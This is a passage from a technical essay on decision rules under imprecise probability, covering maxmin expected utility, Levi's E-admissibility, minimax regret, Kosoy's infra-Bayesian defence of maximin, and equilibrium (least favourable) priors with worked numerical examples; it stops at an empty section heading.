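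The proof constructs $C$ from the agent's preferences. The agent is indifferent between each act and some constant lottery. Let $a$ list an act's utility in each state, and let $I(a)$ be the utility of the equivalent constant lottery. By certainty-independence, scaling $a$ by a positive factor scales $I(a)$ by the same factor, and adding a constant to $a$ adds the same constant to $I(a)$. Uncertainty aversion gives $I(a+b)\ge I(a)+I(b)$. A separating-hyperplane argument then shows that, for each $b$, there is a prior under which the expectation of $b$ is $I(b)$ and the expectation of any other $a$ is at least $I(a)$. The closed convex hull of these priors is $C$, and $I(b)$ is the minimum expectation of $b$ over $C$.

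Gajdos and colleagues start from the observation that the agent's information motivates this theory but is not part of the model. In their model, the agent ranks pairs, each consisting of an act and a set $P$ that contains the true distribution. They show that the agent evaluates each pair by the act's minimum expected utility over a selected part of $P$, which may be all of it, a single prior, or something in between. Under further axioms, the selected part is $P$ shrunk towards a central point by a factor $\varepsilon$. For the urn with $\varepsilon=0.25$, the range from 0 to 2/3 shrinks to the range from 0.25 to about 0.42. Someone who sees an agent pay up to 0.25 for the bet on black therefore can't tell whether the agent has evidence of at least 23 black balls or has no evidence and only a mild dislike of ignorance.

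So the theorem does not show that an agent ought to take the worst case over everything its evidence allows. Even an ordinary Bayesian satisfies the axioms, with a $C$ that contains one prior. Gajdos and colleagues report that a model by Wang does require taking the minimum over the entire information set, but only with a much stronger axiom of ambiguity aversion. Gilboa and Schmeidler offer two readings of $C$. It can be a set of priors that replaces a Bayesian's single prior, or it can be the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem. On the second reading, their axioms support the minimax criterion that Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 for experimenters without a known prior. Kosoy's incomplete models are closer to this second reading, because they describe a property the world might have, but the reading needs its own argument for setting $C$ equal to the model.

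### Four rules, four answers

One rival rule, Levi's E-admissibility, requires an option to be the best available under at least one prior in the set. Maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley endorsed, is more permissive and rules out an option only if another available option has higher expected utility under every prior in the set. Minimax regret, the rule Kosoy first proposed, selects the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the option's value and the best value attainable in the true environment.

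Suppose a coin's probability of heads, $p$, is between 0.25 and 0.75. The agent may take a ticket that pays 2 on heads, a ticket that pays 1 on tails, 0.60 in cash, or a ticket that pays 0.65 on heads and 0.30 on tails. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, uses the example adapted here to distinguish maximin, maximality and E-admissibility.

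| Option | Value at $p=0.25$ | Value at $p=0.75$ | Worst case | Largest regret | E-admissible | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | **0.25** | yes | yes |
| Tails ticket | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | yes | yes |
| Cash | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.90 | no | yes |
| Consolation | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.94 | no | no |

A maximin agent takes the cash. An agent that minimizes regret takes the heads ticket, because taking the cash forgoes 0.90 if the coin favours heads. Levi's rule allows either the heads ticket or the tails ticket, since heads is best when $p$ is above 1/3 and tails is best when it is below. It excludes the cash, because at every $p$ one of those tickets is worth at least 2/3, which is more than the cash. Maximality excludes only the consolation ticket, which pays slightly more than the cash on heads but is worth less at every $p$ in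 the range.

Troffaes (2018) proves in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* that E-admissible options and maximin options are maximal, once the agent has discarded options that do no better than another in any state and worse in some. A maximin option need not be E-admissible, as the cash example shows. He also points out that the sets of E-admissible and maximal options never grow as the set of priors shrinks, so an agent with little information has many permissible choices. Maximin usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance, so the precision of its answer doesn't indicate how much the agent knows.

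The rules also differ in how much of the belief they use. Schervish and colleagues consider the same coin with $p$ strictly above 0.4. A ticket paying 1 on heads is then better than 0.40 in cash under every prior, but maximin ranks them equally because their expected payoffs have the same greatest lower bound. The set of priors has to be closed to rule out such cases.

A common argument against beliefs without exact probabilities is that they expose the agent to a Dutch book, a collection of bets that loses money whatever happens. Schervish and colleagues prove that maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all avoid this, provided the agent accepts only bets that the rule strictly favours over not betting. If a finite collection of bets lost money in every state, its total expectation would be negative under any prior in the set. At least one bet would then have a negative expectation under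 that prior, and none of the three rules strictly favours such a bet.

### Levi's case against mandatory maximin

Levi argues against the view that rational agents must maximize the worst case, which he attributes to Gärdenfors and Sahlin. In his example, an agent is offered two gambles on a hypothesis whose probability $x$ the agent leaves open anywhere from 0 to 1. The first gamble wins \$55 if the hypothesis is true and loses \$45 if it is false. The second swaps these payoffs. The agent may also refuse both. In dollars, the gambles have expected values $100x-45$ and $55-100x$. These add up to 10, so at every $x$ at least one gamble has an expected value of \$5 or more.

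His argument runs as follows:

1. An agent may be unable to rule out all probability distributions but one. Every distribution it has not ruled out is then fit for evaluating its options.
2. An option is admissible only if it is best under at least one of those distributions.
3. Refusing both gambles is best under none of them.
4. Maximin nevertheless requires refusal, since its worst case is 0 and that of each gamble is −\$45.
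5. Maximin therefore requires an inadmissible choice, and can't be a general requirement of rationality.

Levi argues by analogy with belief that an option should be judged admissible only if some permissible expectation makes it optimal. He compares judging any other option admissible to judging a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible.

Levi then takes \$10 off every payoff of the gambles, so that each wins \$45 or loses \$55. For $x$ between 0.45 and 0.55 both gambles now have negative expected values, so refusal becomes E-admissible. Levi's rule therefore responds to the change in stakes, whereas maximality permits all three options in both versions and maximin requires refusal in both. Levi objects to maximality on this ground, but the lack of response counts against maximin as well.

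Levi does allow the worst case as an optional tie-breaker among E-admissible options. He says this is "not a counsel of pessimism", because it expresses a secondary value rather than a judgement about probabilities. Oddly, the tie-breaker can make the choice between two options depend on whether a third is available. If the only options are the first gamble and refusal, both are E-admissible and the tie-breaker selects refusal. Adding the second gamble makes refusal inadmissible, so the first gamble becomes permissible. Levi accepts this as a result of having indeterminate probabilities. Gärdenfors and Sahlin count it as an advantage of their own rule that it ranks all options in one consistent order.

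The strength of this argument against maximin depends on whether the agent can randomize. Schervish and colleagues prove that if an option is best under no prior in a closed convex set, then some random choice among the E-admissible options beats it under every prior in the set. In Levi's example, a fair coin toss between the two gambles has an expected value of \$5 whatever $x$ is. A maximin agent that can toss the coin in private prefers this to refusal, and so no longer disagrees with Levi. Troffaes gives a similar case, in which maximin selects a sure 2.35 although a 20–80 lottery between two other options has an expected value of 2.40 under every prior. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that such mixtures are available, but Levi considers them the exception.

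The disagreement is therefore real for agents without private randomness, including the deterministic policies that Kosoy and Appel mostly study. If such an agent refuses both gambles, it knows that one of them has a higher expected value than refusing, but it is protected from a \$45 loss. Levi's analogy doesn't show that this is irrational, because choosing an option doesn't commit anyone to claiming that it is best. An agent that values a guarantee can reject the condition that an admissible option must be best under some prior, but it then has to explain why guarantees matter.

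Walley had a separate worry about maximin. An agent that refuses each of the two gambles when they are offered one at a time ends with nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed \$10. Levi replies that an agent that expects both offers should consider them together. The quasi-Bayesian rule does this automatically because it ranks policies for the whole history, and the policy "accept both" has a worst case of \$10. If the agent's model leaves open whether the second offer will come, the \$10 is no longer guaranteed.

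### Kosoy's defence

Kosoy uses maximin because it gives a learning agent guarantees. If the true environment has one of the properties in the agent's prior, and the agent can learn to exploit those properties, the agent's expected utility converges to at least the maximin value for that property. Choosing by the best case gives no such guarantee.

Her further argument is that maximin covers nearly every performance demand one might make of a learning agent. Let $\gamma$ be the agent's discount factor. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent gives distant rewards almost the same weight as immediate ones, so time spent learning costs it less and less. With utilities between 0 and 1, consider a demand of the form

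$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}V_\gamma(\pi_\gamma,\mu)\ge f(\mu)\quad\text{for every environment }\mu,$$

where $f$ specifies how well the agent must do in each environment. To turn this into a fuzzy belief, fix $\gamma$ and let $c$ be the supremum of $f$. Set $\varphi(\mu)=f(\mu)+1-c$. The value formula for fuzzy beliefs becomes

$$V(\pi,\varphi)=1+\inf_\mu\big(V(\pi,\mu)-\varphi(\mu)\big)=c+\inf_\mu\big(V(\pi,\mu)-f(\mu)\big),$$

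which is at least $c$ exactly when the policy meets the demand everywhere. A fuzzy belief must also be concave, and $f$ may not be. But expected utility is linear in the environment, so a policy that achieves $f$ in several environments also achieves the weighted average of those levels in their mixture. One can therefore replace $f$ by the smallest concave function above it without making the demand any stricter.

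Several familiar goals have this form:

- For an incomplete model $\Phi$, let $f$ equal some level $m$ on $\Phi$ and 0 elsewhere. A maximin policy for $\Phi$ meets this demand if any policy can.
- To do at least as well as a fixed policy $\pi_0$, let $f(\mu)=V(\pi_0,\mu)$.
- For minimax regret, let $f(\mu)$ be the best value attainable in $\mu$. No policy may be able to meet this demand in full, but maximizing the infimum above still minimizes the largest shortfall.

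The regret case can be checked on the coin with $p$ between 0.25 and 0.75. The best attainable value is 0.75 at one end and 1.50 at the other, and the smallest concave function above the best values is the straight line $0.375+1.5p$. Subtracting this line from the value of the heads ticket, $2p$, leaves $0.5p-0.375$, which is lowest at $p=0.25$, where it equals −0.25. The same calculation gives −1.25 for the tails ticket and −0.90 for the cash. These are the largest regrets from the table with their signs reversed, so the agent takes the heads ticket. (To fit the scale from 0 to 1, one would halve all the payoffs, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

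Kosoy concedes that this generality is also a drawback, since a framework that can express almost anything imposes few constraints. Any policy $\pi_0$, however foolish, is optimal under the fuzzy belief that requires doing at least as well as $\pi_0$. It has value $c$ under this belief, and no policy can have a higher value, because every policy does exactly as well as $\pi_0$ in an environment where actions make no difference. Every policy is thus a maximin policy for some fuzzy belief, so saying only that an agent uses maximin rules out no behaviour. The same is true of Bayesian theory, since every policy is Bayes-optimal under a prior that assigns probability 1 to an environment where actions make no difference.

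So the argument shows that maximin is a convenient language for stating goals, but not which goals to adopt. Kosoy similarly regards the framework as a starting point, from which researchers must still prove which classes of fuzzy hypotheses an agent can learn, and with how much data and computation.

The translation also changes what a belief means. In the regret example, the coin with $p=0.75$ gets a higher degree of membership than the coin with $p=0.25$ only because the agent can win more with it, although the agent considers neither coin more plausible. An incomplete model is a claim about the world, that the true environment is in the set, but such a fuzzy belief specifies how well the agent should do in each environment. The argument does not apply to Levi's rule, which requires an option to be best under some prior and sets no lower bound on performance.

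### Is maximin too pessimistic?

Critics object that worst cases can be arbitrarily far from what usually happens. Anyone might have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, but sensible people don't choose plans by how well those plans would turn out in that event. How a maximin agent treats the risk of a stroke depends on which environments are in its set. Suppose a walk is worth 1, staying in is worth 0.5, and a stroke reduces either to 0.

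| What the incomplete model allows | Walk, worst case | Stay in, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any probability of a stroke, wherever the agent is | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Any probability outdoors, at most one in a million indoors | 0 | 0.4999995 | stay in |
| At most one in a million in either place | 0.999999 | 0.4999995 | walk |

The agent has no basis for choosing with the largest set, never leaves the house with the middle one, and behaves as most people do with the smallest. Kosoy answers the objection along these lines. The agent has a prior over many incomplete models, one of which can bound the probability of a stroke, and if it learns this bound, it will plan accordingly. It assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. For fatal events, the evidence would have to come from other people's medical records, since the agent can't learn from its own death.

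Narrowing the set never lowers any policy's worst case, because a minimum over fewer environments can't be smaller. Suppose the agent facing Ellsberg's urn concludes that it holds at least 20 black and at least 20 yellow balls. The bet on black is now worth at least 2/9, about 0.22, so the agent will pay 0.20 for it. If the urn holds only nine black balls, the agent loses 0.10 per draw on average, whereas an agent that keeps the full range refuses the bet and loses nothing. Narrowing the set to escape pessimism therefore adds the risk that the true environment lies outside it, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

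Another complaint is that the unknown parts of the world are usually more like noise than like an enemy. Excluding environments that react to the agent doesn't fully answer this. The contents of the urn are fixed before anyone bets, yet the worst-case value of the bet on black is still 0. Murphy is only a way of describing the minimum, which is just as low when nobody chooses it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) defends the worst case for situations where the agent's models may be wrong or the environment may respond to its policy, arguing that the average over a posterior may then be the wrong quantity to maximize. This argument supports maximin in those situations but doesn't answer the complaint for ordinary noise.

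Some of the apparent harshness of the maximin rule comes from using sets that either fully include or fully exclude each model. If utility is linear in money and the belief is a closed convex set, the worst-case expected gain from a bet is proportional to the stake. The agent therefore bets either as much as it can or nothing, unless the worst case is exactly 0. A person who slightly suspects that a coin favours heads might prefer to bet a little, and fuzzy beliefs allow this. Suppose an agent with 0.50 to stake bets an amount $s$ on heads at even odds, and its belief about the probability $q$ of heads is $\varphi(q)=1-0.6|q-0.7|$. For stakes up to 0.30, Murphy does best to leave $q$ at 0.7, and the agent's value is $0.5+0.4s$. For larger stakes, Murphy does better to set $q=0$ and incur the penalty of $1-\varphi(0)=0.42$, and the value is $0.92-s$. The agent's value therefore rises until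 the stake reaches 0.30 and then falls, so it stakes exactly 0.30.

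## Equilibrium priors: why a maximin policy is Bayes-optimal for one

A maximin agent doesn't need a prior to choose its policy, but the policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior if the agent can randomize in private and the game against Murphy meets a few mathematical conditions. The agent's policy is then one side of an equilibrium, and Murphy's side is such a prior. Under these conditions, Levi's objection that there may be no prior for which the agent's choice is best doesn't apply.

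### The game and the minimax theorem

The agent picks a policy $\pi$ from a set $\Pi$. Without seeing the agent's choice, Murphy picks an environment $\mu$ from a convex set $\Phi$ to lower the agent's expected utility $V(\pi,\mu)$. Murphy gains nothing by picking at random, because $\Phi$ already contains every average of its members. An equilibrium prior is an environment $\mu^*$ in $\Phi$ that makes the agent's best attainable expected utility as low as possible. If $\Phi$ consists of all mixtures of a few basic environments, $\mu^*$ can be described by the weights it puts on them.

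The minimax theorem, in a form that suits this game, has four conditions:

- $\Pi$ and $\Phi$ are convex, so each side can mix its options.
- Both sets are compact, which means that every infinite sequence of members has a subsequence converging to a member.
- $V$ is continuous, so small changes in the probabilities change expected utility only a little.
- $V$ is linear in each side's mixtures.

Under these conditions,

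$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\min_{\mu\in\Phi}V(\pi,\mu)=\min_{\mu\in\Phi}\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V(\pi,\mu).$$

Maurice Sion's later version requires compactness on only one side, but the other side may then have no best choice, only choices that come arbitrarily close to the common value.

The conditions are easy to check when there are finitely many actions and observations and the interaction ends after a fixed number of rounds. For a complete history $h$ with utility $u(h)$, let $\pi(h)$ be the product of the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to the actions in $h$, and let $\mu(h)$, as before, be the product of the probabilities that $\mu$ gives to the observations. Then

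$$V(\pi,\mu)=\sum_h \pi(h)\,\mu(h)\,u(h).$$

A policy and an environment are thus each a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1. The sum is linear in each list, and therefore continuous. The set of lists that come from policies is closed and bounded in finitely many dimensions, so it is compact. The set of all environments is compact for the same reason, so $\Phi$ is compact if it is closed.

With infinitely many rounds, discounting can replace the fixed ending. Suppose each reward $r_n$ is between 0 and 1 and utility is $(1-\gamma)\sum_n\gamma^n r_n$. Everything after the first $n$ rounds then contributes at most $\gamma^n$, which is less than 0.00003 for $\gamma=0.9$ and $n=100$. Expected utility therefore depends almost entirely on finitely many probabilities, which makes it continuous. For compactness, any infinite sequence of environments has a subsequence along which the probabilities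 of all one-round histories converge. That subsequence has a further subsequence along which the probabilities of all two-round histories converge, and so on. The first member of the first subsequence, the second member of the second, and so on form a subsequence that converges to an environment. Compactness can fail if there are infinitely many possible observations. If the $n$-th environment always produces observation number $n$, the probability of each particular observation tends to 0, so the limit isn't an environment.

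To see why discounting matters, suppose an agent may press a button once. The button pays 1 if pressed in round $m$ or later and 0 otherwise, and the agent can't tell whether it works yet. $\Phi$ contains an environment for each finite $m$, along with their mixtures. Without discounting, the agent can't guarantee a positive expected payoff, because however it randomizes, Murphy can choose $m$ so late that the agent has almost certainly pressed too early or will never press. But if Murphy has to fix a distribution over $m$ first, the agent can get arbitrarily close to 1 by waiting until the button almost certainly works. The two sides of the theorem are therefore 0 and 1. With discounting, both are 0, since a very late payment is worth almost nothing.

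### What memory contributes

Mixing two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ means that a lottery at the start selects one of them, and the agent follows it throughout. An agent that remembers its whole history can get the same result from a single policy that randomizes along the way. If the lottery selects $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$, this policy takes action $a$ after history $h$ with probability

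$$\frac{\lambda\,\pi_1(h)\,\pi_1(a\mid h)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_2(h)\,\pi_2(a\mid h)}{\lambda\,\pi_1(h)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_2(h)}.$$

This is the earlier formula for mixing two environments, with actions in place of observations. An agent has perfect recall if it remembers its past actions and observations, and Harold Kuhn proved the equivalence for such agents in 1953.

This equivalence can fail if the agent forgets its earlier choices. Suppose a courier sends one half of a message in the morning and the other half in the evening, each by the left or the right bridge. Murphy closes one bridge for the day, and the courier finds out only the next day what arrived. The message is worth 1 if both halves arrive and 0 otherwise. A courier with perfect recall can pick a bridge by a fair coin toss in the morning and use it again in the evening, which succeeds with probability 1/2 whichever bridge Murphy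 closes. A courier who forgets the morning's choice can guarantee a success probability of at most 1/4, by tossing the coin again in the evening. But if Murphy picks the bridge to close by a fair coin toss, even the forgetful courier can succeed with probability 1/2 by always using the left bridge. The forgetful courier's maximin value is therefore 1/4 and the minimax value is 1/2. The theorem doesn't apply because this courier's policies don't form a convex set.

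### The proof

Suppose the two values are equal, and call the common value $v$. Let $\pi^*$ be a maximin policy and $\mu^*$ an equilibrium prior.

1. $\pi^*$ guarantees $v$, so $V(\pi^*,\mu)\ge v$ for every $\mu$ in $\Phi$. In particular, $V(\pi^*,\mu^*)\ge v$.
2. $\mu^*$ holds every policy to $v$, so $V(\pi,\mu^*)\le v$ for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$. In particular, $V(\pi^*,\mu^*)\le v$.
3. Hence $v\le V(\pi^*,\mu^*)\le v$, and $V(\pi^*,\mu^*)=v$.
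4. By step 2, no policy has an expected utility above $v$ under $\mu^*$. Since $\pi^*$ has exactly $v$, it is Bayes-optimal for $\mu^*$.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give the same argument in terms of losses. The argument needs the minimax theorem only to show that the two values are equal. They differ for the forgetful courier. The courier's maximin policy, tossing a coin twice, is worth 1/4 under every prior, whereas always using the bridge that is more likely to be open is worth at least 1/2. The maximin policy is therefore not Bayes-optimal for any prior.

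For agents that meet the conditions, the maximin policy is thus E-admissible, which settles the dispute with Levi in their case. The dispute remains for deterministic agents, because their policies don't form a convex set.

### Two actions and two environments

Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B in one of two environments, and let $p$ be the probability of environment 1. The set $\Phi$ contains all mixtures of the two environments, so $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1.

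| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Expected utility at $p$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | $p$ | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | $0.5(1-p)$ | 0 |
| A with probability 1/3, otherwise B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Murphy chooses $p$ to make the better of the two actions worth as little as possible. A is worth $p$, which rises with $p$, and B is worth $0.5(1-p)$, which falls, so Murphy makes them equal by setting $p=1/3$. This is the probability of environment 1 under the equilibrium prior, and it makes each action worth 1/3. If the agent plays A with probability $a$, it expects $a$ in environment 1 and $0.5(1-a)$ in environment 2. The lower of these is highest when they are equal, at $a=1/3$, so the maximin policy plays A with probability 1/3 and has an expected value of 1/3 in both environments.

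The agent's probability matches Murphy's only because A pays only in environment 1 and B only in environment 2. The two probabilities differed in the earlier farmer example, where the probability of planting rice was 1/3 and the probability of a wet season was 1/2. The agent plays B more often than A because B pays half as much when it succeeds, so the agent has to play it more often to bring its result in environment 2 up to its result in environment 1.

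If the agent learns that $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.9, A is worth at least 0.5 and B at most 0.25. Murphy's best choice is $p=0.5$, which becomes the equilibrium prior, and the agent always plays A, which guarantees it 0.5. It has no reason to randomize because B is worse than A for every $p$ in the range.

*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) describes a graph of expected utility against the prior that covers both versions. Each fixed policy is a straight line. The best attainable expected utility at each prior is the highest of these lines, which forms a convex curve, and Murphy looks for the curve's lowest point within the allowed range. In the example, the curve falls from 0.5 at $p=0$ to 1/3 at $p=1/3$ and then rises to 1 at $p=1$. The maximin policy for the full range is the horizontal line through the lowest point. From 0.5 to 0.9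 the curve only rises, so its lowest point in that range is at $p=0.5$, where it coincides with the line for A.

Some, but not all, maximin policies are therefore equalizers, which have the same expected utility throughout the set. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014) states that if a game of this kind has a value, then some equalizing policy is optimal for a minimax prior. This claim holds for the full range but not for the range from 0.5 to 0.9, where the expected utility of the optimal action A varies from 0.5 to 0.9.

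If the agent's information allowed only values of $p$ above 0.5, $\Phi$ would not be closed. A would still be the maximin choice, and the greatest lower bound on its expected utility would be 0.5, but the agent could expect more than 0.5 under every member of $\Phi$. Grünwald and Dawid show that in a finite problem like this one, the equilibrium prior lies in the closure of $\Phi$, which here includes $p=0.5$.

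An equilibrium prior is a poor guide to what the agent believes, because it depends on the payoffs. If B paid 0.25 instead of 0.5 in environment 2, the equilibrium prior for the full range would give environment 1 probability 0.2, even though the agent's knowledge would be the same. An agent with many decisions to make may therefore need a different equilibrium prior for each, unless it treats them all as one long problem with a single policy. An equilibrium prior can also give probability 0 to an environment that the agent considers possible. Suppose we keep the original payoffs and add a third environment in which both actions pay 0.6. The maximin policy is still to play A with probability 1/3, which yields 0.6 in environment 3 and 1/3 in the other two. Under the equilibrium prior, this policy's average must be 1/3, and any weight on environment 3 would raise the average above that.

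### When there are several equilibria

If $(\pi_1,\mu_1)$ and $(\pi_2,\mu_2)$ are Nash equilibria of the game, then so are $(\pi_1,\mu_2)$ and $(\pi_2,\mu_1)$. By the saddle-point inequalities, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are maximin policies, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are equilibrium priors. The proof above applies to any maximin policy paired with any equilibrium prior.

Every maximin policy is therefore Bayes-optimal for every equilibrium prior, so the agent does not need to guess which one Murphy picked. Games where the players have common interests lack this property. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if each follows a different equilibrium.

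The A/B example has several equilibrium priors if we add an action C that pays 0.4 in both environments. Over the full range of $p$, the agent can now guarantee 0.4 by playing C, and Murphy can keep it from getting more than 0.4 by choosing any $p$ from 0.2 to 0.4. C is Bayes-optimal for all of these priors. At $p=0.3$, for instance, A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.35, both less than C's 0.4.

There are several maximin policies if the agent has the two original actions and $p$ ranges from 1/3 to 0.9. The equilibrium prior is $p=1/3$, and every policy that plays A with probability at least 1/3 guarantees 1/3. These policies can differ at other values of $p$. At $p=0.9$, A alone is worth 0.9, while the policy that plays A with probability 1/3 is worth 1/3. Since A alone is at least as good as the others at every $p$ in the range, a sensible agent would choose it, but the maximin rule by itself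 doesn't require this.

### Wald's least favourable priors

Statisticians call an equilibrium prior a least favourable prior, and the idea goes back to Wald's minimax criterion. In Wald's setting, a policy is a decision rule that specifies an action for every possible dataset, and Murphy chooses a prior over an unknown parameter. Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, gives the example of Alice, who must decide from trial data whether to approve a drug but can't settle on a prior for its effect.

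In a small version of Alice's problem, the drug helps either 3/4 or 1/4 of patients, and the trial has one patient. The right decision, worth 1, is to approve the drug in the first case and reject it in the second. Suppose Alice approves the drug if and only if the patient improves. She is then right with probability 3/4 in either case. If her prior gives the two cases even odds, no rule does better, because the first case becomes three times as likely as the second if the patient improves, and a third as likely if not. Even odds are the least favourable prior, because she can't average more than 3/4 under them and her rule guarantees 3/4 under any prior. Statisticians often find minimax rules this way, by guessing a prior, working out a Bayes-optimal rule for it, and checking that the rule's worst case is no lower than its average under the prior.

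Adusumilli extends the method to cases where the data may also be misleading. Alice's trial was run only in Pennsylvania, and the drug may work differently elsewhere. He enlarges her set of models to include every model within a fixed relative entropy of it, and shows that the best decision in the enlarged problem is a minimax decision for an exponentially transformed loss, which gives large losses more weight. Finding this decision still involves searching for a least favourable prior. In the large-sample limit he studies, the best rules for estimating an effect and for assigning a treatment are the same as if the model were correct, however large the allowance for error.

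In all these problems the agent commits to a rule before it sees the data. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) distinguishes this from updating the set of priors first and then applying minimax. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) finds that the two procedures generally lead to different decisions when choosing between two treatments, so the theorem doesn't justify applying minimax after updating. It also finds that the rule chosen in advance may assign treatment at random for some data, as the agent does between A and B.

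### Maximum entropy as a worst case

The principle of maximum entropy selects from a set of distributions the one with the highest Shannon entropy, $H(P)=-\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x)$, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. Supporters and critics have long disputed its rationale. Grünwald and Dawid show that it gives the equilibrium prior for one decision, announcing a forecast under the logarithmic score (minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened). If the true distribution is $P$, the best forecast is $P$ itself, and its expected loss is $H(P)$. Murphy maximizes this lowest attainable loss by picking the distribution in the set with the most entropy.

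Suppose a sensor reports 0, 1 or 2, and the forecaster knows only that the average report is 10/7. The distribution with the highest entropy and this average is $P^*=(1/7,\,2/7,\,4/7)$. Each probability is twice the one before, so a forecaster who announces $P^*$ has a log loss of $\ln7-x\ln2$ when the report is $x$. This loss is linear in $x$, so its expectation is $\ln7-\tfrac{10}{7}\ln2$, about 0.956, for every distribution with this average. No other forecast can guarantee an expected loss this low, because if the true distribution is $P^*$, every other forecast has a higher expected loss. A forecaster who called the three reports equally likely would have a loss of $\ln3$, about 1.099, whatever the report.

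For other decision problems, Grünwald and Dawid replace Shannon entropy with a generalized entropy, the lowest expected loss attainable under $P$. In any game with a saddle point, Murphy's equilibrium prior maximizes this quantity. The generalized entropy depends on the decision problem, so maximizing Shannon entropy can give the wrong prior. In the A/B example with the full range of $p$, Shannon entropy is highest at $p=1/2$, where A is worth 0.5 and B only 0.25. An agent that adopted this prior would play A and get nothing in environment 2.

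Grünwald and Dawid decline to advocate either maximum entropy or the worst-case rule. Someone who already accepts the worst-case rule can take their equivalence result as a reason to maximize entropy, but the result gives no reason to accept the rule. They also warn that maximum entropy's known conflict with Bayesian updating carries over to their generalized version of it.

### Worst-case priors for learning agents

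Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. Their environments are Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. They prove that the maximin and minimax values are equal for a finite set of these processes, given finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed number of rounds. Because randomizing at each step is equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy at the start, they can treat the problem as a finite game and apply von Neumann's theorem.

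Finding the equilibrium prior can be hard even in such finite problems. With two actions and two observations per round, an agent that acts three times has 128 deterministic policies, since it must choose an action for each of seven possible situations (one in the first round, two in the second and four in the third). An agent that acts ten times has $2^{1023}$ deterministic policies.

Kleine Buening and colleagues mostly study regret instead of utility, because an unrestricted Murphy could pick a process in which all rewards are zero. Whether a minimax theorem holds for regret depends on what the agent's result is compared with. Suppose it is compared with the best value attainable in the true environment, as before. In the A/B example, an agent that plays A with probability $a$ has a regret of $1-a$ in environment 1 and $0.5a$ in environment 2. The larger of these is smallest at $a=2/3$,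 where both are 1/3. Murphy can also force an expected regret of 1/3 by setting $p=1/3$, since both actions then have that expected regret. So the theorem holds here. The equilibrium prior is the same as for utility, but the agent that minimizes worst-case regret plays A twice as often as the maximin agent.

Now suppose regret is measured against the best policy for Murphy's prior. An agent that knows the prior has no regret, so the game's value is 0 when Murphy chooses first. An agent that must choose first can't bring its largest regret below 1/3, because Murphy can put all the probability on one environment. The theorem fails because this kind of regret is not linear in the prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that it fails whenever two of the possible processes have no optimal policy in common.

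*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) proves a minimax theorem with far fewer assumptions. In its setting, an adversary fixes a sequence of outcomes in advance, and the learner sees only a signal about each outcome. Regret is the learner's shortfall from the best single action for the true sequence. The learner must have finitely many actions, but the signals and outcomes are unrestricted. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove the theorem by representing policies as mixtures of deterministic ones, showing that the set of these mixtures is compact, and applying Sion's theorem. Since the adversary's set of strategies need not be compact, they equate the smallest worst-case regret with a supremum over priors. No single prior has to reach that supremum, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium prior exists.

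It is still useful for proving that good policies exist. If for every prior some policy has an expected regret of at most $R$, then, up to an arbitrarily small margin, a single policy has a regret of at most $R$ against every sequence. For a learner that chooses among $k$ slot machines over $n$ rounds and sees only the payoff of the machine it chose, Lattimore and Szepesvári derive a regret bound of $\sqrt{2kn}$, half the best earlier one, though their proof doesn't provide the policy. With ten machines and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 447.

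*Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) extends the equality to problems with continuous states and actions, under additional conditions on the regret. In their own experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues computed approximate worst-case priors for several learning problems. The priors differed between problems, and the policies derived from them were more robust than Bayes-optimal policies for a uniform prior.

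## Why acting on the equilibrium prior is not enough

A maximin policy is Bayes-optimal for an equilibrium prior, but a policy that is Bayes-optimal for that prior may not achieve the maximin guarantee. In the A/B example, A and B are each worth 1/3 under the equilibrium prior, $p=1/3$, and so is every mixture of them, so every policy is Bayes-optimal. But always playing A earns nothing in environment 2, and always playing B earns nothing in environment 1. Only the policy that plays A with probability 1/3 guarantees 1/3.

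In an equilibrium, the policy has to be best for the prior and the prior has to be worst for the policy. Bayes-optimality covers only the first requirement. If $\pi$ is Bayes-optimal for the equilibrium prior $\mu^*$, its expected utility there equals the maximin value, so $\pi$ is a maximin policy exactly when

$$V(\pi,\mu^*)\le V(\pi,\mu)\quad\text{for every }\mu\in\Phi.$$

Always playing A fails this test, because moving from $p=1/3$ to $p=0$ lowers its value from 1/3 to 0.

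### When the Bayes-optimal policy is unique

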